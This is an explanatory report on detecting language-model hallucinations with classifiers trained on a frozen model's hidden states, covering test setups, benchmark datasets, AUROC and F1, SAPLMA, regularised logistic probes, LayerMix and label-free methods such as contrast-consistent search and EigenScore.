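# Detecting hallucinations from the hidden states of a frozen language model

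## What is a hallucination detector built on a frozen model?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can produce hallucinations, which are fluent passages that are false or that the documents in its prompt do not support. A hallucination detector takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how likely the answer is to contain a hallucination. Some detectors compute this score with a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside a language model as it processes the text. The language model is called "frozen" because it is left unchanged.

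Detectors matter partly because hallucinations will probably persist despite training, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. After its first round of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, it should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong. Later training can lower the rate, but most benchmarks give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train for high benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses.

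### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. The answers conflict with facts about the world rather than with a document, since none was provided. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this a factuality hallucination.

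The other kind occurs mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving a question about preparing for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised an appointment between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", which contradicts the passage whether or not it is medically correct. Huang and colleagues call this a faithfulness hallucination, though they also use the term for answers that ignore an instruction or contradict themselves.

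A statement's faithfulness to a source text does not always match its factual accuracy. Niu and colleagues count a statement as hallucinated if the source does not mention it, even when it may well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) count a factually wrong answer as faithful if it agrees with the supplied text. A detector trained on labels for faithfulness therefore learns a somewhat different task from one trained on labels for factual accuracy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions of hallucination.

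Researchers use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" inconsistently. Huang and colleagues describe a convention in which an extrinsic hallucination is one that can't be verified from the available sources. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector: information gathered from other tokens in the text (attention), and the result of a further computation on that one vector (the feed-forward step). In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out some details,

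$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $f$ are the attention and feed-forward contributions. This vector is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Llama-3.1-8B, a common model in this literature, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token answer produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Most detectors use a tiny part of this, often the hidden state from one layer at the last token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole question and the whole answer.

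The simplest classifier that can read a hidden state is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(\text{hallucinated}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The phrase "no parameter updates" can mislead, because the probe is still trained. With Llama-3.1-8B, training sets the probe's 4,096 weights and one constant, while the language model's roughly eight billion parameters keep their values. Some probes are larger, such as the small multilayer network in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which also leaves the base model unchanged. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) is a borderline case. Besides the probe, it trains a few artificial token vectors and inserts them into the input, which changes the model's hidden states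 but not its weights.

Because the model is frozen, adding the detector cannot change how it answers. The probe is also tied to the exact version of the model it was trained on. Even numerical precision matters. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, accidentally ran a model at a different precision from the one they had used to fit the probe, and detection got noticeably worse.

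### The alternatives

The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) groups detectors by what they need from the model. Methods that compare sampled answers need only text, likelihood methods need the probabilities the model gave its tokens, and hidden-state methods need access to the model's internals.

One way to detect hallucinations is to show the answer to the same model or another one and use the probability of a reply such as "true" as the score. A second is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, on the theory that hallucinated answers will vary between samples. A third is to fine-tune a model as a checker. Ravi and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 2,400 examples to write out its reasoning and a verdict of pass or fail.

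"Frozen" and "fine-tuned" describe the detector, because fine-tuning changes the weights of the model that checks the answer. The model that generated the answer may well stay unchanged.

### Who wrote the answers in the test

Published tests of these detectors differ in where the answers come from.

In a supplied-answer test, the benchmark provides the answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) joined each prompt to a ready-made answer, ran the model over the combined text once without generating anything, and recorded the hidden states. About half of the answers were true. In the simplest of the four datasets, the prompt "The capital of France is" appears once with "Paris" and once with "Berlin".

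This set-up is simple and easy to run, and it needs no extra labelling. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, chose it to study how true and false text differ inside a model without the complications of free generation, and they limit their conclusions to that setting. But the model might never have written "Berlin" by itself. A high score therefore shows that the probe can tell the benchmark's true answers from its false ones, but doesn't show that it can catch the model's own mistakes.

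Papers use different names for this kind of test. Aiersilan calls it "paired-label", and Lee and colleagues call it "paired-example". Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, use "teacher-forced", but they describe prompts that contain both the correct and the false answer, whereas Aiersilan gives the models one answer at a time.

An own-answer test uses answers that the probed model wrote freely, so the probe is tested on real errors in the proportion the model makes them. Mrykhin and Malykh had Qwen3 models answer trivia questions and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. The probe then had to pick out the wrong answers. However, a person or program has to grade every answer, and simple text matching will mark some good answers wrong because of unexpected wording.

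The remaining kind of test uses answers written by other models. Rathmayr and colleagues give a frozen "observer" model the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and they probe the observer's hidden states. They use only the text of the answer, not the hidden states of the model that wrote it (the generator). This is the only option for outsiders when the generator is a model such as GPT-4, whose hidden states they cannot see.

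A detector's score means little without knowing what kind of test produced it, because similar probes can score almost perfectly on answers supplied to the model and much lower on answers the model generated.

### Four datasets

Four datasets recur throughout this literature:

- In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans present 817 questions in 38 categories that invite popular misconceptions (what happens if you smash a mirror?), with true and false reference answers.
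- HaluEval, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), has 30,000 examples for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on instruction, plus 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels.
- RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied sources, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages.
- HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues built, has about 15,000 sets of context, question and answer from six existing datasets, with labels for whether the context supports the answer.

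Only the 900 RAGTruth items in HaluBench are natural model output, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu list the dataset as freely generated text. Ravi and colleagues report that GPT-4o made the false answers for four of the six sources by slightly altering correct ones, and another 10,000 questions come from HaluEval, whose false answers were also produced deliberately. The difference could matter a good deal because, as Niu and colleagues warn, artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from those that models produce unprompted.

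You also can't tell from a dataset's name which kind of test was run. In Lin and colleagues' main task, models write their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Aiersilan uses the same questions but supplies the reference answers.

People also disagree about some of the labels. Two annotators working independently agreed on 91.8% of RAGTruth responses, and an outside validator who checked 100 TruthfulQA questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the validator's mistakes, but very small differences between detectors still deserve some suspicion.

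### Measures and base rates

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, it needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common hallucinations are in the test.

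A working system does need a cut-off, above which it flags the answer. Precision is then the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinations that get flagged. F1 combines them into their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. Unlike AUROC, it moves with the base rate, meaning the share of answers that are hallucinated in the material under test.

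Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 15% of correct answers. Here is what it does with 1,000 answers at two base rates (the numbers are invented):

| Hallucinated answers | Caught | Correct answers flagged | All flags | Flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 135 | 215 | 37% | 0.51 |
| 500 | 400 | 75 | 475 | 84% | 0.82 |

The detector is the same in each row. When hallucinations are rare, there are many more correct answers for it to flag by mistake, so most of its alarms are false. The second row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false answers.

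Real base rates vary even more than this. In RAGTruth, which uses models from 2023, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of 989 question-answering responses, about 5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct hallucinated in 958 of 1,033 descriptions of businesses written from structured data, about 93%. Suppose the invented detector still caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 15% of other responses in both cases, which is a generous assumption. About 21% of its flags would be right in the first case and 99% in the second.

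A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are hallucinated. A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its probabilities are too high. Calibration also tends to get worse when the base rate of hallucinations differs from the one in the training data.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B as it read 15,090 RAGTruth responses, then tested it on 2,700 more. The same six other models generated the responses in both sets. Across the whole test set, where 34.9% of responses were hallucinated, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894 and an F1 of 0.763 at a cut-off of 0.5. The predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 9 percentage points on average across probes on Qwen2.5 14B and three other models. But on the two generators that hallucinated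 only about 10% of the time, F1 at the same cut-off fell to about 0.40. Anyone using such a probe on a generator that rarely hallucinates would first have to check the cut-off against labelled answers from that generator.

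## How is a classifier trained on hidden states?

To train a probe, a developer needs labelled answers and the hidden states that a frozen model computes for them. Fitting the probe then takes seconds. The developer's main decisions are which answers to label and which hidden states to keep.

### From labelled answers to hidden states

Each training example is a question with an answer and a label, which in this report is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. Some papers reverse the labels, which only flips the signs of the weights. Aiersilan used at most 400 examples from each dataset, while Lee and colleagues used between 4,135 and 20,000.

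A classifier has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. Aiersilan trained on 70% of each dataset, used 10% for checks during development (validation), and tested on the other 20%, about 80 answers. Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and averaged the scores.

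Next, the developer runs one forward pass of the model over each question and answer and saves the hidden states. Because the model is frozen, the developer can reuse these states to train any number of probes. Trying another layer only requires fitting another small classifier to the saved vectors.

### Which layer and which token

A layer near the middle of the model is usually a good choice. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted probes at ten depths in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using answers supplied with TruthfulQA. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.89 one eighth of the way up the model, and between 0.937 and 0.971 from three eighths upward. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model, instead of the best layer for each dataset, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

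The layer should be chosen using training or validation data. Testing all 32 layers and reporting the highest score uses the test answers to choose the layer, which slightly inflates the score. Lee and colleagues call a layer chosen this way the "oracle" layer.

Many probes, including those in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), use only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on the whole text. The main alternative, used by Hussain and Kantarcioglu and by Rathmayr and colleagues, is to average the hidden states over the answer. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on TruthfulQA, averaging lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016, while scoring every token with the last-token probe and keeping the highest score lowered it by 0.05 to 0.10. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the options on Llama-3.3-70B by how well probes carried over between different kinds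 of material, and averaging worked best. It therefore seems unsafe to assume either choice is better without testing it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* takes another approach and scores each token separately with a small neural network.

### Fitting the weights

The numbers in a hidden state can have very different scales, so the usual next step is to standardise them: subtract each number's average over the training set and divide by its standard deviation. The probe then turns the result into a probability of hallucination as before,

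$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

with the standardised hidden state as $h$. Logistic regression looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that give high probabilities to the hallucinated training answers and low ones to the correct answers. In its regularised form it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \big[-y_i \log p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

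where $y_i$ is the label of answer $i$. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The first term penalises large weights, and a small $C$ makes that penalty count for more.

The penalty matters because the probe has so many weights. In each round of Lee and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had 4,096 weights to fit from about 3,300 examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new answers correctly. On instruction-tuned models, changing $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised Lee and colleagues' average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use cross-validation to choose among four values of $C$. Rathmayr and colleagues limit the probe differently, by confining its weights to the directions in which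 hidden states vary most.

Here is an invented case in which a hidden state has only two numbers (left unstandardised to keep the arithmetic simple). The average is (1, 0) for correct answers and (3, 1) for hallucinated ones, and training has produced $w = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $b = -1.8$. A new answer has the hidden state (2.5, 1), so

$$w \cdot h + b = 0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times 1 - 1.8 = 0.6, \qquad \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$$

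and the probe puts the chance of a hallucination at about 65%. A state exactly at the correct average would get 27%, one at the hallucinated average 73%, and one halfway between them 50%.

The last step is to choose a threshold, using validation data. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this answer, but one of 0.7 would not. The default of 0.5 can be a poor choice even for a probe that ranks answers almost perfectly. On Aiersilan's simplest dataset, which covers facts like the capital of France, the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, yet it classified only 93.3% of answers correctly at a threshold of 0.5. A better threshold would have fixed most of those errors.

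### SAPLMA

SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations") was an early detector of this type. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it on 6,084 short statements about six topics, roughly half of them true. For five topics, they made true statements from tables and false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen's atomic number as 34. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

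SAPLMA's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the statement. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate version on each of five layers, from the middle of the model to the last. They expected the last layer to be used mainly for predicting the next token and the early layers for extracting low-level features of the text, so they did not know in advance which layer would work best.

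Each classifier was also tested on a topic missing from its training data. For example, the classifier tested on statements about cities was trained only on the other five topics, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about cities.

The first version, which Azaria and Mitchell posted in April 2023, covered only OPT-6.7b. The classifier did best on layer 20 of 32, with an average accuracy of 71%. The published version added Llama 2 7B, where layer 16 did best with 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Guessing would get about 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b whether statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, got 54%, as did an identical network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model.

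Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and trained their classifier, SAPLMA, again. Accuracy on the training data was 62.5% with shuffled labels and 86.4% with real ones, so the classifier wasn't simply memorising. This is good evidence that the real labels follow some pattern in the hidden states, but that pattern need not be truth itself. Later work, including *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), tested SAPLMA further.

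SAPLMA did less well on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three human judges labelled 48.6% of these true. A classifier trained on all six topics of supplied statements reached 64% accuracy at its best layer, this time the 28th. Its AUROC was 0.76 and it rated about 70% of the sentences as true, which suggests that much of the error came from the threshold. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

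Some of these sentences were also hard to label. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

### How much one direction can do

After SAPLMA, researchers proposed many probes that were more elaborate. Lee and colleagues tested whether the added complexity was worthwhile. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets (TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source texts). All the tests used supplied answers. The probes took the standardised hidden state at the last token as input.

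Regularised logistic regression with $C = 0.001$ reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, with a minimum of 0.937. These scores use the oracle layer, but nested cross-validation, a stricter procedure, changed them by at most 0.010.

Lee and colleagues then looked at what the probe was using. Let $\mu_0$ be the average hidden state of correct answers and $\mu_1$ that of hallucinated ones. The mean-difference direction is

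$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the simplest possible detector scores an answer by $\delta \cdot h$, which measures how far its hidden state lies along that direction. In the invented example, $\delta = (2, 1)$.

| Classifier (average over nine combinations, supplied answers) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean-difference direction plus four further dimensions | 0.891 |
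| Discriminant with covariance shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean-difference direction | 0.499 |

A classifier that uses only a single direction in the hidden states achieves most of the best score's improvement over guessing, even though that direction accounts for less than 3% of the hidden states' total variance. The two classes' averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along this direction.

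The 0.499 looks like the most dramatic number in the table. Lee and colleagues take it as confirmation that the direction is necessary for detection. For a linear classifier, though, it is close to a mathematical certainty. Removing $\delta$ from the training data makes the two class averages identical. Now start logistic regression at $w = 0$, with $b$ set to match the share $\pi$ of hallucinated answers. The slope of the average loss at that point is

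$$-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

which is zero when the averages are equal. Since the loss has no other valleys, zero weights are already the best solution, and a probe with zero weights can only guess. The result would come out this way for almost any dataset. It does not mean that the other dimensions are useless, and the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 shows that they are not.

### Correlations, and why they are hard to estimate

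Dimensions that say nothing about hallucination by themselves can still help a probe by cancelling noise. In the invented example, the weights (0.8, 0.4) point in exactly the same direction as $\delta$. That is the right answer if the two numbers vary equally and independently within each class. (With bell-shaped distributions, a variance of 2.5 for each number, and as many hallucinated answers as correct ones, logistic regression would settle on precisely those weights given enough data.)

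Suppose instead that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, so that when the first is unusually high, the second usually is too. The best direction is now proportional to (2, −1). The second weight is negative even though hallucinated answers average higher on the second number, because subtracting that number removes variation the two share. AUROC is 0.78 along the mean difference and 0.84 along the new direction. Standardising would not have produced this improvement, because it rescales each number separately.

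The new direction is the Fisher discriminant,

$$w_F \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each number varies within a class and how each pair of numbers varies together. The discriminant maximises the gap between the classes relative to the spread inside them. It equals the mean difference only when that spread is the same in every direction.

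The example also shows what goes wrong when $\delta$ is removed. Removing it from a two-number state leaves the first number minus twice the second, which averages 1 for both classes. A linear classifier can't separate the classes using this remainder alone. But the Fisher direction (2, −1) is 0.6 times (2, 1) plus 0.8 times (1, −2), so it relies heavily on the remainder.

The discriminant is hard to compute for real hidden states. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, $\Sigma_W$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the formula uses its inverse. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. Even with somewhat more examples, some directions will appear to have almost no spread by chance, and the formula gives those directions very large weights.

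Covariance shrinkage deals with this by mixing the estimated covariance with a perfectly even one. Sadeghi and Becker write it as

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the mean difference, and a small one trusts the estimated correlations. On supplied TruthfulQA answers, their best results came when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.960 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.961 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.968 for Gemma-3-12B.

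Lee and colleagues' shrinkage discriminant scored 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and regularised logistic regression. They conclude that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of estimating covariance, and that the remaining 0.032 may reflect distributions that are not bell-shaped. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect to shrinkage because it discourages large weights on directions that the data constrains poorly.

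The signal is linear but not quite confined to a single direction. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference alone scored 0.596, while the adjusted direction scored 0.968 on the same answers. Most of that model's mean difference seems to lie along directions with very large spread and little information. Sadeghi and Becker used raw hidden states, whereas Lee and colleagues standardised theirs, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. The signal is also spread widely over the individual numbers in the hidden state. Lee and colleagues scored 0.840 using 100 numbers picked at random, slightly more than with the mean difference, and 0.933 using 200 selected numbers.

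The length of the false answers probably doesn't explain the mean difference, because classifying answers by length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, far below the probe's. Lee and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 during a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Pushing states away from the hallucinated side raised the score and pushing towards it lowered the score, with a total difference of 5.8 percentage points. Ten random directions showed no such trend. The paper's formula, taken literally, has the opposite sign from its description. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the style of the false answers could still contribute to the mean difference.

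The full logistic regression was a more accurate detector, but pushing along its weights had a weaker effect. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern for truthfulness in all three of their models, where the best direction for detecting false answers changed the model's preference between answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A neural network can draw a curved boundary, while a linear probe can draw only a flat one, but this flexibility has barely improved detection for whole answers. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units on the same hidden states, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations. Aiersilan compared a linear probe with a two-layer network on three models and four datasets and found differences of at most 0.01, which is well within the noise for tests of about 80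 answers.

A neural network sometimes does worse than a linear classifier. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes on true and false statements and found that two linear methods, logistic regression and the support vector machine, were the most accurate, ahead of a neural network. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes on Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. Neural networks were rarely much better than linear probes, and they did far worse in several conditions where one class had few examples, probably because they overfitted.

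Lee and colleagues' version of SAPLMA averaged 0.919, lower than their logistic regression. Their other network, which can also learn a non-linear boundary, had exactly the same average as logistic regression, so SAPLMA's lower score seems to come from how it was trained rather than from being non-linear.

They also built twelve more complex designs. Eleven could be scored on the dataset they were trained on, but the twelfth could not, because it aligns the hidden states of one dataset with those of another. None of the eleven came close to 0.952. The best, a two-layer network based on the idea of layers as steps in time, scored 0.890. The worst scored 0.680 and replaced the hidden state with 256 scores derived from the model's vocabulary.

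Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the information the designs discard. One design, which scored 0.773, reduces the whole stack of layers to 12 numbers describing how the vector's length changes from layer to layer, so it loses all information about the vector's direction. Another, which scored 0.834, looks for directions in which the two classes have different spreads, although the useful difference is between their averages.

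That explanation doesn't cover every case. One design concatenated the hidden states of three layers and fitted the same regularised logistic regression. It scored 0.870, although the middle layer, one of the three, scores 0.941 by itself, so the drop wasn't due to missing information. The classifier may have had too many weights for the data, with three times as many as for a single layer, but a well-tuned penalty should have prevented most of the drop.

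Lee and colleagues also built these designs to test particular ideas about geometry, and say the designs are not competitors to the best published systems. They ran one published system, CLAP, from its official code. CLAP is a probe that uses attention across layers, and it scored 0.928, though it was designed for text that a model is generating, not for this setting. The results strongly support trying regularised logistic regression first, but are weaker evidence against complex probes in general.

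### LayerMix

The best layer varies between models and, to a lesser extent, between datasets. In Lee and colleagues' tests it was between 12 and 14 for Llama, between 14 and 16 for Mistral, and 18 for Qwen. Neighbouring layers did nearly as well. Their method, LayerMix, uses this in three steps:

1. For every layer, run five-fold cross-validation on the training data with regularised logistic regression, and record the average AUROC.
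2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores. For Qwen on TruthfulQA these were layers 17 to 21.
3. Train one probe on each of the five, using all the training data, and average their five probabilities for each new answer.

Layer selection does not use the test answers. With 5,000 examples, scoring all the layers takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and training the final probes takes another five seconds.

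LayerMix averaged 0.954. The best single layer, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918. Averaging probes from all the layers gave 0.944, so selecting layers helps. Using anywhere from three to ten layers gave 0.952 to 0.954, so the number selected hardly matters within that range.

The improvement in accuracy is tiny, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but the method lets a developer match a score that would otherwise require hindsight. Using the middle layer is simpler and lowers the score by about 0.013.

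The pattern held across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. LayerMix matched, beat, or came very close to the best single layer in 72 of 75 tests. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters mostly scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and the largest reached 0.98 on TruthfulQA. Scores rose with model size with some exceptions, although Lee and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic. On HaluEval, the best layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 0.970 at 8 billion parameters and 0.965 at 70 billion.

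### The pilot on the model's own answers

All of these scores come from answers supplied to the model. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions; 447 answers were factual and 370 were hallucinated. They scored these answers using the mean-difference direction from the supplied answers and got an AUROC of 0.477. The sampling error is about 0.02, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing.

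They then computed a second mean-difference direction from the model's own answers and compared it with the first. The cosine between the two was −0.095, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because 817 examples give only a rough estimate of a direction in 3,584 dimensions, but there is no sign of a shared direction.

Lee and colleagues compare the 0.477 with the 0.943 that a probe scored on supplied answers with the same model and dataset. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the 0.943 comes from the full classifier and the 0.477 from the mean difference alone. On supplied TruthfulQA answers, the mean difference alone scored 0.815 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the drop is more fairly described as one from about 0.8 to chance. Lee and colleagues give no score for the full classifier on the model's own answers,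 or for a new probe trained on those answers.

Even so, the pilot means we can't use the headline 0.952 to estimate how well the same probe would catch a model's own hallucinations. The geometry analysis has the same limit, because the direction that dominates in one setting was useless in the other.

SAPLMA's results suggest that the collapse isn't inevitable. Its classifier was also trained on supplied statements, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.76 on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, though these were single factual sentences, much like its training data. The pilot also doesn't rule out the training method, since a developer can apply the same steps to answers that the model wrote, as Mrykhin and Malykh did.

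## Can a detector work with few labels or none?

Labelling is often the most laborious part of building a detector. SAPLMA needed thousands of labelled statements, and a developer who trains on a model's own answers has to label a new set for every new model. Researchers have tried to replace these labels with logical rules, disagreement between sampled answers, unlabelled answers, and answers that another model is prompted to write. Detectors built without labels work on some datasets and fail on others. In one set of tests, a few dozen labels worked nearly as well as full labelling, although tuning the detector took another hundred labels.

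### A statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the hidden state at the end of each version. They then trained a linear probe to put the two versions in opposite classes, without labels showing which version was true.

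Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" version and the "No" version being true. The loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Training minimises the average loss over all the questions.

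The two versions are easiest to tell apart by their last word, "Yes" or "No". To keep the detector from relying on that word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from each "No" state, before training.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. They also outline a way to choose between the readings without labels, but in practice a few labelled questions would be enough.

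Trained on about 600 unlabelled questions from each of ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. That is slightly better than the models' own outputs, which were right 67.2% of the time after being adjusted so that each answer came up half the time. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, 12.5 points more than CCS.

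A more serious problem is that CCS could reach a low loss using any property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks, such as being the answer a character in the text would give, rather than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the versions, so CCS picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

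CCS has also been inconsistent on free-form answers. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) ran it on answers from Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.679 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.51 to 0.53 on three other datasets.

Asking the model for a verdict needs no labels either, but the result can depend on the wording. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.479 when "No" meant the answer was correct, and 0.754 when "0" meant it was correct. Qwen2.5-14B's results varied less, at 0.802 and 0.838.

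### Disagreement between sampled answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked the same question again. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure this disagreement in the hidden states instead of the text. Their score, EigenScore, involves no labels and no training:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. For each answer, the software takes the last token's hidden state from the middle layer and subtracts the average of that vector's own numbers.
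3. It puts the dot products between all pairs of these vectors into a 10-by-10 matrix, adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry, and finds the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how far the vectors spread out in separate directions.

With $K$ answers, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

and a higher score means more disagreement. Suppose there were only two answers, each with a vector of length 1. If the vectors were identical, the eigenvalues would be 2.001 and 0.001 and the score would be −3.1. If they had a cosine of 0.9, the score would be −0.8, and if they were perpendicular, it would be about 0.

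Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on answers from LLaMA and OPT models. EigenScore had a higher AUROC than a method that compares the wording of the ten answers, by up to 0.056 on CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation) and 0.089 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, the best method was perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model and requires only one answer.

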